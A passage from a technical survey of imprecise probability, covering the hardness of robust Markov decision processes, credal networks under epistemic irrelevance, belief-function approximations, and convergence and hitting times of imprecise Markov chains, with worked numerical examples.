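| One button pays with a fixed probability p, the other with 1 − p, and p can be anything from 0 to 1 | 2.37 |
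| Each button has its own unknown probability of paying | 0 |

In the first case, the planner guesses once, sees the result and presses the right button from then on. In the second, nature can set p = 1/2, which leaves nothing to learn. In the third, it is possible that neither button ever gives a reward. The first case allows only two models, and the second also allows the mixtures between them. Adding the mixtures does no harm when there is only one press, but it makes remembering past results useless. Grand-Clément credits Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) with proving that a planner facing general sets may need to remember the past.

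### Hardness when states are linked

Once the set of possible transition probabilities links different states, even finding the worst case of a fixed policy becomes NP-hard. Grand-Clément's proof adapts one by Joel Goh and colleagues. In it, a traveller moves between n towns on one-way roads, earning 1 on each visit to a home town and nothing elsewhere. The planner has no choices, and nature sets the probability of taking each road. The probabilities on the roads out of each town must sum to 1, and so must those on the roads into it. The condition on incoming roads links the towns.

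Nature tries to bring the traveller home as rarely as possible. The condition on incoming roads keeps the average time between visits home to at most n steps, so the discounted total is at least 1/(1 − γⁿ), or 2.44 for five towns and a discount factor of 0.9. The total equals this bound only if the traveller always returns after exactly n steps, which requires a round trip that passes through every town once. Deciding whether a road map has such a trip is NP-complete, and an efficient way to compute the worst case would also solve that problem efficiently. Without the condition, the set would be rectangular and the Bellman recursion would find the worst case easily.

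Two possible models are enough to make planning hard. The proof in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) starts from the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two parts with equal sums. At each step the planner assigns the next number to one of two parts. The planner's loss is the sum of the first part in one model and the sum of the second part in the other. For the numbers 3, 2, 2 and 1, the best split is 3 + 1 against 2 + 2, with a worst-case loss of 4. The result concerns policies that never randomise. A planner who tossed a coin for every number would have an expected loss of half the total in either model.

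Planning can also become hard when costs are linked across states. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that finding even a near-optimal policy is NP-hard when the transition sets are sa-rectangular but nature must choose a single cost function for all states from a finite list.

Some worst-case criteria are hard to optimise even with rectangular sets. A policy's regret is how much less it earns than the best policy for the true transition probabilities. For the machine with a survival probability between 0.8 and 0.9, the largest regret is 1.13 for servicing every day and 0.57 for running every day. Of these two policies, running therefore minimises the largest regret, while servicing is the maximin choice. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimising the largest regret is NP-hard even with sa-rectangular sets in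 which each uncertain transition has just two possible outcomes and nature can make either one certain. The best policy depends on the transition probabilities in all states at once, so the worst case can no longer be found state by state.

Mistakes made while learning matter less if the planner cares only about the average reward over an endless future. Suppose that nature chooses once, from a set that may link states in any way. If a learner's total shortfall from the best policy grows more slowly than time, its average reward in the limit equals that policy's, whichever model nature chose. No policy has a better worst case, because nature can always pick the model whose best policy earns least. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) uses this idea to turn learning algorithms into optimal policies for sets that are not rectangular. In the room with two buttons, a wrong first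 guess does not lower the long-run average. But the criterion ignores how long learning takes, which may matter to a planner with a finite life.

### Keeping every undominated policy

Researchers in imprecise probability objected to maximin on other grounds. They argued that a planner should keep both of two policies if the bounds do not settle which is better. Harmanec (1999), in *A generalization of the concept of Markov decision process to imprecise probabilities*, gives each policy an interval of expected total reward. One policy is preferred to another if its lower bound exceeds the other's upper bound. The method works backwards from the last decision and discards a policy only if another is preferred to it in some state at some time.

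Harmanec's example has two states, two actions and two decisions, which gives 16 policies, and the method keeps five of them. In one state at the second decision, the first action's interval is 0.15 to 0.25 and the second's is 0.10 to 0.20. The method keeps both actions because the intervals overlap, although both of the first action's bounds are higher. It discards one policy whose upper bound in one state is 0.37, because another policy's lower bound there is 0.375. It always keeps the maximin policy, because no other policy has a higher lower bound.

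Troffaes (2004), in *Learning and Optimal Control of Imprecise Markov Decision Processes by Dynamic Programming*, objects that this way of comparing policies violates the principle of optimality, which requires the remainder of an optimal policy to be optimal too. Suppose the first step earns an unknown amount between 0 and 10, and the second step offers a choice between 1 and 2. Taking 1 gives a total between 1 and 11, and taking 2 gives a total between 2 and 12. These intervals overlap, so neither policy is preferred at the outset, even though 2 is the better choice at the second step. Harmanec knew of this problem and avoided it by rejecting policies that are beaten at any point, not just at the start. The resulting set is sensible, but it is not the set of policies that are undominated at the outset.

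Troffaes compares policies by the difference between their rewards. In the example, the unknown amount is the same for both plans and cancels out, leaving a difference of 1. In general, Troffaes separates the uncertainty into a parameter θ, which the planner's actions do not affect, and exact probabilities for each value of θ. One policy is preferred to another if the difference between their expected total rewards has a positive lower expectation, given what is known about θ. Backward recursion then finds all the undominated policies if the planner knows only that θ lies in some set, and if every next state always has a positive lower probability. These conditions describe a nature that chooses one exact model at the start and keeps it.

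This version also allows learning. In the imprecise Dirichlet model, when n of N observed moves from x went to y, the probability of moving from x to y is (sθ + n)/(s + N), where θ is an unknown prior probability and s sets the weight of the prior. With s = 2 and θ almost unrestricted, a machine that survived 9 of 10 days has a survival probability between 0.75 and 0.92. After 90 of 100 days the range is 0.88 to 0.90. As the ranges narrow, fewer policies remain incomparable. But the recursion has to run over all possible histories instead of all states, so the computation still grows exponentially with the number of steps, and Troffaes considers a direct implementation feasible only for small systems.

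If the machine's survival probability is fixed somewhere between 0.8 and 0.9, neither running every day nor servicing every day is preferred, because running is better at 0.9 and servicing is better at 0.8. If servicing earned only 0.5 a day, it would be worth 3.45, less than running is worth even at 0.8, and the planner could drop it. Keeping all undominated policies reflects the bounds more accurately than giving a single answer, but the planner still has to choose one of them.

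### Factored and partially observed processes

When a process has too many states, one can merge some of them or describe the transitions with a credal network. In *Using Mathematical Programming to Solve Factored Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Probabilities*, Delgado, de Barros and colleagues (2011) use a two-layer network for each action, with one layer for the current variables and one for the variables at the next step. The possible transition distributions are those that factorise over this graph, as in the strong extension.

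Factorising rules out some bad cases. If two machines each work tomorrow with a probability of at least 0.7, and the network has them fail independently, at least one works with a probability of at least 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Without independence they might always fail together, and the bound would be 0.7. But finding the worst case now means minimising a sum of products of unknown probabilities, which is no longer a linear programme.

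A workshop with 20 machines, each working or broken, has 1,048,576 states, so even writing down the value function is hard. Delgado and colleagues approximate it by a weighted sum of simple functions, such as one constant and one function per machine, which leaves 21 weights to find. They compute the weights and nature's probabilities together by solving a single multilinear programme. The programme starts with a constraint for every state and action, but the structure of the network lets them remove many of these. On benchmark problems with millions of states, they report relatively low errors and solution times orders of magnitude shorter than those of exact methods that ignore the structure.

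The network also links the states again, because a table entry for one machine applies in every state where that machine's parents have the same values. The programme treats that entry as one unknown, while the Bellman recursion picks the worst distribution separately in each state. The two methods agree if one choice of the entries is worst in all those states, but they can differ if a machine's failure is bad in some of them and good in others, as they did for t and 1 − t.

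Itoh and Nakamura (2007) extended imprecise probabilities to processes whose state the planner must infer from observations. There, too, one choice by nature has several effects. In the example of the fault and the alarm, the lowest probability of an alarm and the lowest probability of a fault after an alarm came from different networks. A recursion that let nature choose separately for the observation and for the hidden state would wrongly combine these two probabilities.

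## 2008 to 2025: a weaker notion of independence in credal networks

Backward recursion lets nature's choice of distribution for one variable depend on everything that has already happened. The strong extension of a credal network forbids this because each of its extreme points factorises over the graph. Epistemic irrelevance is a weaker assumption that permits it. One variable is epistemically irrelevant to another if learning the first variable's value doesn't change the credal set for the second, though nature may pick a different distribution from that set for each value.

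Suppose two coins land heads with probabilities p and q, each between 0.4 and 0.6. Under strong independence, they match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This is lowest, at 0.48, when one of p and q is 0.4 and the other is 0.6, and highest, at 0.52, when both are 0.4 or both are 0.6. Now assume only that the first coin is irrelevant to the second. The second coin's probability of heads must still lie between 0.4 and 0.6 after either result, but it can now depend on that result. If it is 0.6 after a head and 0.4 after a tail, the coins match with probability 0.6, and swapping the two values gives 0.4.

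Irrelevance can hold in one direction only. If the second coin may respond to the first in this way, seeing only that the second landed heads widens the range for the first coin's probability of heads from 0.4–0.6 to 0.31–0.69, where the upper end is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16). In a credal network with no arrow between the coins, each is irrelevant to the other, which rules out such cases. *Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2014) works through a network of this kind with coins whose range is 0.5 to 0.6.

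| Assumption | Chance of a match, range 0.4 to 0.6 | Chance of a match, range 0.5 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong independence | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.50 to 0.52 |
| Each coin irrelevant to the other | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.455 to 0.556 |
| First coin irrelevant to the second | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

The case for the weaker assumption, epistemic irrelevance, depends on what a credal set represents. De Cooman, Hermans and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic irrelevance in credal nets*, point out that the strong extension assumes an exact Bayesian network whose parameters are not known precisely. This suits a network whose parameters are hard to measure, but it suits an expert's opinions less well, because there may be no exact opinion behind the range. Epistemic irrelevance does not assume a true network. Every distribution in the strong extension also satisfies the irrelevance conditions, so the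 bounds under irrelevance are never narrower than those under the strong extension, and someone unsure which assumption holds can use them safely.

In a network, the arrows mean that a variable's non-descendants are irrelevant to it once its parents' values are known. Each of these conditions is a set of linear inequalities on the joint distribution, so a linear programme can find the lower probability of any event. But the programme has one unknown for every combination of values, so 20 binary variables give over a million unknowns.

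### Passing messages up a tree

In a tree, every variable has at most one parent. The approach to trees grew out of the event trees for imprecise Markov chains, which Gert de Cooman used in his talk *Irrelevance in credal nets* (2008). In 2010, he and colleagues published an exact algorithm that avoids the huge linear programme.

To bound the probability of a fault given some evidence, the algorithm considers a bet. The bettor pays μ, receives 1 if there is a fault, and gets the payment back if the evidence does not occur. So the net payoff is 1 − μ with a fault and the evidence, −μ with the evidence but no fault, and 0 otherwise. The lower probability of a fault given the evidence is the largest μ at which this bet still has a lower expectation of at least 0. For each guess at μ, the algorithm works from the leaves to the root:

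1. **Branches that do not contain the target.** Each variable sends its parent the lower and upper probabilities of all the evidence in its branch, for every value of the parent. An observed variable multiplies the lower probability of its observed value by the lower messages from its children. An unobserved variable multiplies its children's lower messages and takes the lower expectation of the product. The upper messages follow the same rules with upper bounds. A branch without evidence sends 1.
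2. **The target.** The algorithm multiplies the bet's gains by the lower messages from below and its losses by the upper messages, because nature makes the evidence rare where the bet wins and common where it loses. The target sends the lower expectation of the result to its parent.
3. **The path to the root.** Each ancestor of the target treats the number it receives as a new payoff, multiplies gains and losses by the messages from its other children in the same way, and passes on a lower expectation. If the root's result is negative, the guess was too high.

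The chain from a fault to an alarm to an operator's report shows the steps, with the same intervals as in the 2U example. The probability of a fault is 0.2 to 0.4. The probability of an alarm is 0.7 to 0.9 with a fault and 0.1 to 0.3 without one, and the probability of a report is 0.8 to 0.9 with an alarm and 0.2 to 0.4 without one.

Suppose the operator has reported a problem. The report's lower messages to the alarm are 0.8 and 0.2, and its upper messages are 0.9 and 0.4. If there is a fault, the lower probability of a report is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 and the upper is 0.85. Without a fault, they are 0.26 and 0.55. At μ = 0.3, the lower expectation of the bet is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.62 − 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.55 = −0.045, so μ is too high. At μ = 0.2 it is 0.011, so μ is too low. It is 0 at μ ≈ 0.22, which is the lower probability of a fault given the report. The same calculation for the absence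 of a fault gives an upper probability of a fault of 0.69.

The 2U algorithm gave bounds of 0.25 and 0.67 under strong independence. The lower bound of 0.22 requires an operator who reports with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 when there is a fault but 0.9 and 0.4 when there is none. The strong extension rules this out by requiring the same reporting probabilities in both cases.

For each value of μ, the algorithm does one local calculation per variable and passes the result to the variable's parent, so the work grows linearly with the number of variables. Only the calculations on the path from the target to the root depend on μ, so the algorithm does the others once. If an ancestor of the target has been observed, the path can stop there, because nothing above that ancestor matters. Repeatedly halving the interval that contains μ finds a probability to within 0.001 in about 11 guesses, whatever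 the size of the tree. De Cooman and colleagues speed up the search further by using the fact that the root's result is a concave, non-increasing function of μ.

### Evidence that widens the bounds

A side effect of weaker independence is that an exact probability can become an interval whatever is observed next. Suppose that the probability of a fault is exactly 0.3 and that an alarm sounds with probability 0.8 if there is a fault and 0.2 if there is none. After an alarm, the probability of a fault is 0.24/0.38 = 0.63. The operator, who has heard the alarm, reports it with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9. Under strong independence, the probability of a fault stays at 0.63 whether or not the operator reports the alarm, because the report gives no further information about the fault once the alarm is known. Under epistemic irrelevance, it becomes 0.60 to 0.66 if the operator reports the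 alarm and 0.46 to 0.77 if the operator stays silent.

This effect, known as dilation, arises because irrelevance is assumed only in the direction of the arrows. Once we know whether the alarm sounded, the fault is irrelevant to the report, but the report need not be irrelevant to the fault. If the operator can also see the machine, the report may depend on the fault in some unknown way, so the wider interval is appropriate. If the operator knows only about the alarm, the extra width comes from leaving out something the modeller knows. De Cooman and colleagues suggest adding further irrelevance statements to prevent unwanted dilation, but they do not give an algorithm for the resulting models.

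They also measured how much wider the bounds become in random chains of binary variables, observing the last variable and asking about the first. In chains of more than ten variables, the interval under irrelevance was on average about 0.3 wider than the 2U interval, a large gap for a probability, whatever the chain's length. The tree algorithm can therefore replace exact inference under strong independence without giving bounds that are too narrow, but its bounds are often much too wide. When the evidence comes earlier in the chain than the variable of interest, irrelevance and strong independence give the same bounds.

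### Reading Dante with an imprecise model

A hidden Markov model is a Markov chain of unobserved states, with one observation that depends on each state. It is a tree, so the algorithm applies to its imprecise version. De Cooman and colleagues tested the algorithm on the first two cantos of Dante's *Divine Comedy*. The hidden states were the letters, and the observations were the same letters with artificial errors like those of a text scanner. The team obtained the credal sets from letter counts with the imprecise Dirichlet model. Its intervals narrow as the counts grow, so they are wider for the letter after a rare one than for the letter after a common one. For each position, the program returned every letter that no other letter beat, where one letter beats another if the difference between their probabilities has a positive lower expectation.

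An ordinary hidden Markov model identified 93.96% of 7,743 letters correctly. The imprecise model returned a single letter in 7,369 cases and was correct in 95.43% of them. In the other 374 cases, it returned about three of the alphabet's 21 letters on average. The right letter was among them 93.58% of the time, while the ordinary model was right in only 64.97% of the same cases.

The imprecise model's settings guarantee that the letters it returns always include the ordinary model's answer, so the two models give the same answer whenever the imprecise model returns a single letter. The imprecise model is no better at recognising letters, but it flags the 5% on which the ordinary model is unreliable. Processing each letter took less than a second.

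### Easy and hard graphs

Mauá and colleagues classified how hard it is to compute exact bounds under each assumption. The table shows what was known in 2014. "Easy" means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and the last column shows whether the two assumptions are known to give the same bounds.

| Network and question | Strong independence | Epistemic irrelevance | Same bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
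| Naive Bayes | Easy | Easy | Yes |
| Hidden Markov model, last state | Easy | Easy | Yes |
| Hidden Markov model, other questions | Unknown | Easy | No |
| Tree without evidence | Easy | Easy | Yes |
| Tree with evidence | NP-hard | Easy | No |
| Polytree, binary variables | Easy (2U) | Unknown | No |
| Polytree, up to three states | NP-hard | NP-hard | No |
| Any graph | Hard for NP with a PP oracle | Hard for NP with a PP oracle | No |

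Strong independence and irrelevance differ most clearly on trees with evidence. Mauá and colleagues prove that inference in these trees is NP-hard under strong independence, even if one variable has three states and the rest have two. In the proof, the three-state variable is the root, and each of its branches ends in an observed variable with a nearly unrestricted credal set. Under strong independence, the choice of distributions in each branch can't depend on the root's value. A choice that suits one value may be bad for another, so the branches have to be considered together. Under irrelevance, the choice can depend on the root's value, so message passing can handle each branch separately.

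The advantage disappears in polytrees, where variables can have several parents. The proof uses networks whose root variables are unrestricted and whose other variables have exact probabilities. Epistemic irrelevance and strong independence give the same bounds in these networks when there is no evidence. Irrelevance allows any correlation between the roots, but each joint distribution of the roots is a mixture of fixed combinations of their values. An event's probability is the same mixture of its probabilities under those combinations, so its bounds are reached at fixed combinations, all of which the strong extension allows. De Campos and Cozman's clause network has this form, so their proof that bounds on polytrees are NP-hard to compute also applies to epistemic irrelevance.

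Their proof needed variables with many states. Mauá and colleagues get by with three. Their network decides whether a list of whole numbers splits into two parts with equal sums. A chain starts in state 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3 each, and state 3 is permanent. For each number, an unrestricted binary variable decides whether the number threatens state 1 or state 2, and the chain survives in the threatened state with probability 2⁻ᵛ, where v is the number divided by half the total. At the end, the chance of being in state 3 is

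$$1-\tfrac13\big(2^{-v_A}+2^{-(2-v_A)}\big),$$

where v_A is the sum of v over the numbers that threaten state 1. This is largest, at 2/3, when v_A = 1, so the upper probability is 2/3 exactly when an equal split exists. The numbers 3, 2, 2 and 1 reach it, but 3, 3 and 2 reach only 0.662. The hardness remains if every probability in the network has to be positive.

Hidden Markov models are the most important case in practice, because tracking and recognition systems need the probability of the latest state given the observations so far. If we work backwards from the last state, the choice of distribution for each variable that attains the bound depends only on its parent's value, because later variables depend on the past only through that value. Letting the choice depend on the rest of the history therefore doesn't change the bounds, so the tree algorithm's bounds are also exact under strong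 independence.

For other queries, that freedom can change the answer. Mauá and colleagues give a model with two hidden states, where only the second observation has imprecise probabilities. If the second observation is 0, the lower probability that the first was also 0 is 4/7, or 0.57, under strong independence and 13/28, or 0.46, under irrelevance. So strong independence implies that the first observation was more likely to be 0 than 1, while irrelevance doesn't determine which was more likely.

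A naive Bayes network has one class variable, such as a disease, and several features whose only parent is the class. Nature's choice for a feature can therefore depend on the class under either assumption. The fault and the alarm alone form a naive Bayes network with one feature, and the probability of a fault after an alarm is between 0.37 and 0.86 under both assumptions. Adding the operator's report, which depends on the fault only through the alarm, made the bounds differ.

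For general graphs, Jasper De Bock and de Cooman describe beliefs by the bets a person would accept instead of by credal sets. Under the rules in de Cooman's slides, *Imprecise probabilities and some aspects of their connection with GTP* (2010), a person accepts any bet on which they can only gain, refuses any on which they can only lose, and accepts sums and positive multiples of accepted bets. The lower expectation of a payoff is the highest price the person would pay for it. If X is irrelevant to Y, an acceptable bet on Y must remain acceptable when it applies only if X takes a particular value.

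*Credal nets under epistemic irrelevance* (De Bock and de Cooman, 2012) combines the local models of a network into a global one in this language, and their *Credal networks under epistemic irrelevance using sets of desirable gambles* (2013) develops the construction further. De Bock's *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) gives a general theory for all graphs, but the hardness results still hold, so some graphs remain hard.

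### Approximate bounds from belief functions

Strong independence remains the more common assumption. Inference under it is computationally hard on trees, which is a reason to look for fast, conservative approximations. Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025), in *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*, build one from Dempster–Shafer theory and test it on chains, where they can compare it with the exact answer.

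The theory assigns masses to sets of states, and the masses sum to 1. Mass on a set of several states could belong to any of them. The lower probability of a state is the mass on that state alone, and its upper probability is the total mass on all sets that contain it.

The factory from the first example makes full output with probability between 0.2 and 0.5, reduced output with probability between 0.3 and 0.6, and no output with probability between 0.1 and 0.4. The method of Sangalli and colleagues assigns each single state its lower bound, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. It then gives 0.1 to each pair of states and the remaining 0.1 to the set of all three, which reproduces the intervals exactly.

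Suppose that an order ships on time with a probability of at least 0.8 after full output, 0.5 after reduced output and 0.2 after none. To find the lower probability of shipping on time, the method multiplies the mass on each set by the product of these probabilities over the states in the set, and adds up the results:

- single states: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.33;
- pairs: 0.1 × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.066;
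- all three: 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.008.

The total is 0.404, while the exact lower probability is 0.44. The difference comes entirely from the products, since replacing each product with its smallest factor would give the exact value.

Sangalli and colleagues prove that with masses assigned in this way, the computed interval always contains the exact one, for chains of any length. Other masses can break this guarantee, even when they match the intervals. In one of their examples, four states each have a probability between 0.2 and 0.3, and the spare mass goes to two separate pairs. The method then returns a lower bound of 0.54, but the true one is 0.52. For some intervals the standard masses would have to be negative, so the method widens the intervals until none are. An alternative solves a linear programme for each bound to find the masses that give the tightest result, and it excludes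 the sets that could break the guarantee.

In an example with an urn of four colours and a biased coin for each colour, the exact lower probability of heads is 0.328. The widening method gives 0.253 and the linear programmes give 0.286.

With the standard masses, a chain of k variables with n states each takes on the order of kn³ operations. In tests on random intervals, the intervals after a single step were 19% wider than the exact ones for binary variables. For variables with eight states, they were 60% wider with widening and 32% wider with the linear programmes. The errors accumulate along a chain. The intervals for binary variables settled at about 40% wider than the exact ones, and with five states they were already twice as wide as the exact ones.

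Random intervals are often wide, so Sangalli and colleagues also tried narrow ones. When no conditional interval was wider than some ε, the linear programmes almost never produced an interval wider than 3ε, even after 20 variables, whereas the widening method did much worse. They conclude that the approach is usually too imprecise to be practical, except for binary chains and for the version with linear programmes. Backward recursion is already exact and fast on chains, so the approach is not needed there. It remains open whether the linear programmes are as accurate on the graphs where it would be needed.

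## 2012 to 2026: hitting times and long-run averages

The 2009 limit theorem for imprecise Markov chains bounds the chance that a process is in a given state at one distant time. It does not cover chains whose bounds keep depending on the starting state. Other long-run questions include what share of the time a machine will work, how long it will last, and whether it will ever reach some state.

### A test for convergence

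A chain is ergodic if, for every payoff, the bounds on its expected value at a distant time converge to numbers that do not depend on the starting state. The 2009 condition, a top class of states that is regular and absorbing, guarantees this. Hermans and De Cooman showed in *Ergodicity Conditions for Upper Transition Operators* that the condition is also necessary, a result they published in 2012. De Bock, Erreygers and Persiau (2025), in *A convenient characterisation of convergent upper transition operators*, restate it in a form that is easy to check:

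1. Draw an arrow from x to y whenever the upper probability of moving from x to y is positive.
2. Look for groups of states that can all reach one another and have no arrow leading out. There must be exactly one such group, the top class.
3. Find the greatest common divisor of the lengths of the round trips inside the top class. It must be 1, which rules out strict alternation.
4. Starting from the top class, repeatedly add every state with a positive lower probability of moving into the set collected so far. Every state must end up in the set.

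The last step takes at most as many rounds as there are states outside the top class. An ordinary chain always passes it, because its transition probabilities are fixed and cannot be chosen to keep the process out of the top class.

De Bock and colleagues' own result concerns a weaker property, convergence, in which the bounds settle but may have different limits for different starting states. A simplified version of their running example is a court case. At each hearing, the court finds for the plaintiff with probability 1/4 and for the defendant with probability 1/4, and otherwise adjourns. An adjourned case may come back for a hearing on any day, or never. Both verdicts are final, so the chain has two states it can never leave and is not ergodic. The bounds on the chance that the plaintiff has won by a given date still converge as that date moves further into the future.

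| Current state | Long-run chance that the plaintiff has won |
|---|---|
| Verdict for the plaintiff | 1 |
| Hearing | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Adjourned | 0 to 0.5 |
| Verdict for the defendant | 0 |

The lower bounds come from never reopening the case. The upper bounds come from always reopening it, because repeated hearings are equally likely to end in a verdict for either side.

De Bock and colleagues give a sufficient condition for convergence that uses only the arrows and the procedure in step 4. They prove that the condition is also necessary if either every credal set has finitely many extreme points or nature cannot keep the process out of the closed groups forever. If the bounds do not converge, they approach a cycle of finitely many values.

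When all the states can reach one another, convergence and ergodicity are equivalent. Suppose the upper expectations of some payoff converged to different values in different states, and let y be a state with the lowest value. For some number of steps, the upper probability of going from y to a state with the highest value is positive. Applying the upper transition operator that many times would therefore raise the value at y. But the operator leaves a limit unchanged, so the limiting values cannot differ.

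### The ergodic theorem

For an ergodic Markov chain with exact probabilities, the average payoff along almost every path converges to the limiting expected payoff. De Cooman, De Bock and Lopatatzidis (2014), in *A Study of Imprecise Markov Chains*, prove a counterpart for imprecise chains. With lower probability 1,

$$\underline{E}_\infty(f)\le\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}f(X_k)\le\limsup_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}f(X_k)\le\overline{E}_\infty(f).$$

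The two middle terms are the lowest and highest levels to which the running average keeps returning. For the television viewer, whose limiting probability of being on channel a is between 3/7 and 5/7, the share of programmes watched on a ends up in the same range. The share need not settle on one number, because Nature can alternate between favouring a and favouring b, with each stretch much longer than the last, so that the share swings for ever between values near the two ends.

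De Cooman and colleagues needed a new proof of the theorem because they let the transition probabilities depend on the whole past. If one unknown matrix applied at every step, the theorem would follow from applying the classical version to each possible matrix. Their proof relies on a strong law of large numbers: if a bounded quantity has a lower expectation of at least 0 at every step, whatever has happened so far, then with lower probability 1 its long-run average is at least 0.

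This law can give the lower bound. For any positive ε, there is an n such that the lower expectation of f after n steps is within ε of its limit from every state. Then the value of f after n more steps, minus the limit, plus ε, always has a lower expectation of at least 0. The law applies to observations taken n steps apart, and the whole path consists of n such sequences, so the long-run average of f along the path is at least the limit minus ε.

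### Tighter bounds for averages

The ergodic theorem's bounds can be much wider than necessary. Suppose a guard never patrols two nights in a row, and after a night off patrols with any probability from 0 to 1. For any night far ahead, the upper probability of a patrol is 1, because the probabilities can be chosen so that the guard is off until the night before and then patrols. The lower probability is 0, so the theorem only bounds the long-run share of patrol nights between 0 and 1, even though the guard can patrol on at most half the nights.

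In 2020 T'Joens and De Bock, in *Limit Behaviour of Upper and Lower Expected Time Averages*, used an example with the same transitions to argue for bounding the expected average directly. Let S_n(x) be the upper expected total of f over n nights, starting in state x. It satisfies

$$S_{n+1}(x)=f(x)+(\overline{T}S_n)(x),\qquad S_0=0.$$

If f is 1 for a patrol and 0 for a night off, the totals over one, two, three and four nights are 1, 1, 2 and 2 when the first night is a patrol, and 0, 1, 1 and 2 when it is a night off. Both sequences grow by one every two nights.

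The growth rate μ can also come from a single equation. If some function h on the states satisfies

$$f(x)+(\overline{T}h)(x)=h(x)+\mu\quad\text{for every state }x,$$

then S_n(x) stays within a fixed distance of nμ, so the upper expected average converges to μ. Here h(x) measures the advantage of starting in x. For the guard, h is 1/2 for a patrol and 0 for a night off, and μ is 1/2. After a patrol comes a night off, so the equation reads 1 + 0 = 1/2 + 1/2. After a night off, nature's best choice is a patrol, which gives 0 + 1/2 = 0 + 1/2. A solution always exists when all the states can reach one another.

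T'Joens and De Bock prove that the upper and lower expected averages of every payoff converge to limits independent of the starting state if and only if the top class is absorbing. The top class need not be regular, because averaging smooths out alternation. For example, if an exact chain alternates strictly between two states, its state at any time depends on where it started, but its long-run share of time in each state is 1/2. In the earlier variant where nature chose the next state freely with probability 0.1 at each step, the long-run probability of being in a given state at a single time could be anywhere between 0 and 1, but the long-run share of time in that state is between 0.47 and 0.53.

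The upper expected average never exceeds the limiting upper expectation when both exist, because each term of the average obeys the wider bound. T'Joens and De Bock left open whether the ergodic theorem also holds with the tighter bounds. It does whenever the equation for h and μ has a solution. In that case the quantity

$$\mu-f(X_k)+h(X_k)-h(X_{k+1})$$

has a lower expectation of exactly 0 given the past, so by the strong law its long-run average is at least 0. The terms in h cancel between neighbouring steps, apart from the first and the last, which disappear from a long average. So the long-run average of f cannot exceed μ.

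### The time and chance of reaching a target

In *Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains*, Krak, T'Joens and De Bock (2019) studied the hitting time, which is the number of steps a process takes to enter a set of target states A, and the hitting probability, which is the probability that it ever enters A.

For example, a workshop has a broken machine, and each day it repairs the machine, scraps it or sends it to a specialist. The specialist may repair it, scrap it or send it back. The table gives the extreme points of the two credal sets.

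| | Repaired | Scrapped | To workshop | To specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop, first extreme point | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Workshop, second extreme point | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Specialist, first extreme point | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Specialist, second extreme point | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The lower expected hitting time is 0 in the target states, and elsewhere it satisfies

$$h(x)=1+(\underline{T}h)(x).$$

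The upper expected hitting time satisfies the same equation with the upper operator. With both final outcomes as targets, a machine in the workshop takes between 1.52 and 2.14 days on average to be repaired or scrapped. The lower hitting probability p is 1 in the target states and satisfies p(x) = (T̲p)(x) elsewhere, and the upper operator replaces T̲ for the upper hitting probability. The chance that a machine in the workshop is ever repaired is between 0.50 and 0.79.

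Krak and colleagues prove that these bounds are the same whether nature fixes one matrix or chooses a matrix based on the history. A matrix that changes with time gives the same bounds because that case lies between the two. They also obtain the same bounds from a formulation based on betting games instead of sets of processes. The bounds agree because, without a deadline, the prospects of reaching the target depend only on the current state, so nature gains nothing by changing its choice when a state recurs.

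To maximise the chance of repair by a deadline, nature should use the workshop's first extreme point when one or two days remain and the second when more remain. A fixed matrix therefore cannot achieve the maximum if the deadline is more than two days away.

| Question | Fixed matrix | Changing matrix or choice by history |
|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of repair within three days | 0.712 | 0.724 |
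| Highest chance of repair at any time | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| Škulj's chain: lowest chance of state 3 at a distant time | 0.25 | 0.246 |
| Škulj's chain: lowest long-run share of time in state 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Long-run averages behave like hitting times in this respect. If nature picks one distribution for each state that attains the maximum in the equation for h and μ, and always uses it, the transition matrix is fixed and the long-run average under it is μ.

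### Computing hitting probabilities

The Bellman equation for a discounted decision process has only one solution, but the equations for hitting probabilities involve no discounting and can have many. Suppose that in state x nature may choose any mixture of staying and moving, and that a move leads to the target or to a trap with probability 1/2 each. The upper hitting probability from x then satisfies p = max(p, 1/2), which holds for every number from 1/2 to 1. The lower one satisfies p = min(p, 1/2), which holds for every number from 0 to 1/2. Krak and colleagues show that the smallest nonnegative solution is the right one in both cases, so the upper probability is 1/2 and the lower is 0.

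*Computing Lower and Upper Hitting Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (Sangalli, Reubsaet and colleagues, 2025) shows how to make the solution of the lower equation unique. It first finds the states from which nature can avoid the target for ever, using the procedure in step 4 of the ergodicity test but starting from the target. The lower hitting probability is 0 in these states and positive elsewhere. Once those values are set to 0, the equation has exactly one solution. The upper equation can still have several solutions, but it has only one if every state that can reach the target under some of nature's choices can reach it under all of them.

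They also compare four definitions of "lower reachable" in the literature, not all of which are equivalent. For example, a traveller might go to a town either directly or through a village, then leave the town for good the next day. The traveller is certain to visit the town, but for any given day, nature can choose the route so that the traveller is elsewhere. So the lower probability of being in the town is 0 on every day, although the lower probability of ever visiting it is 1. The definitions agree if the process cannot leave the target once it arrives.

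Sangalli and colleagues compute both bounds with a form of policy iteration in which nature is the planner. Each round solves a system of linear equations for the hitting probabilities under the current matrix. It then picks, in each state, the extreme point that minimizes the expected value of those probabilities for the lower bound, or maximizes it for the upper bound. The following rounds compute the lower chance of repair, starting with the first extreme point in both places.

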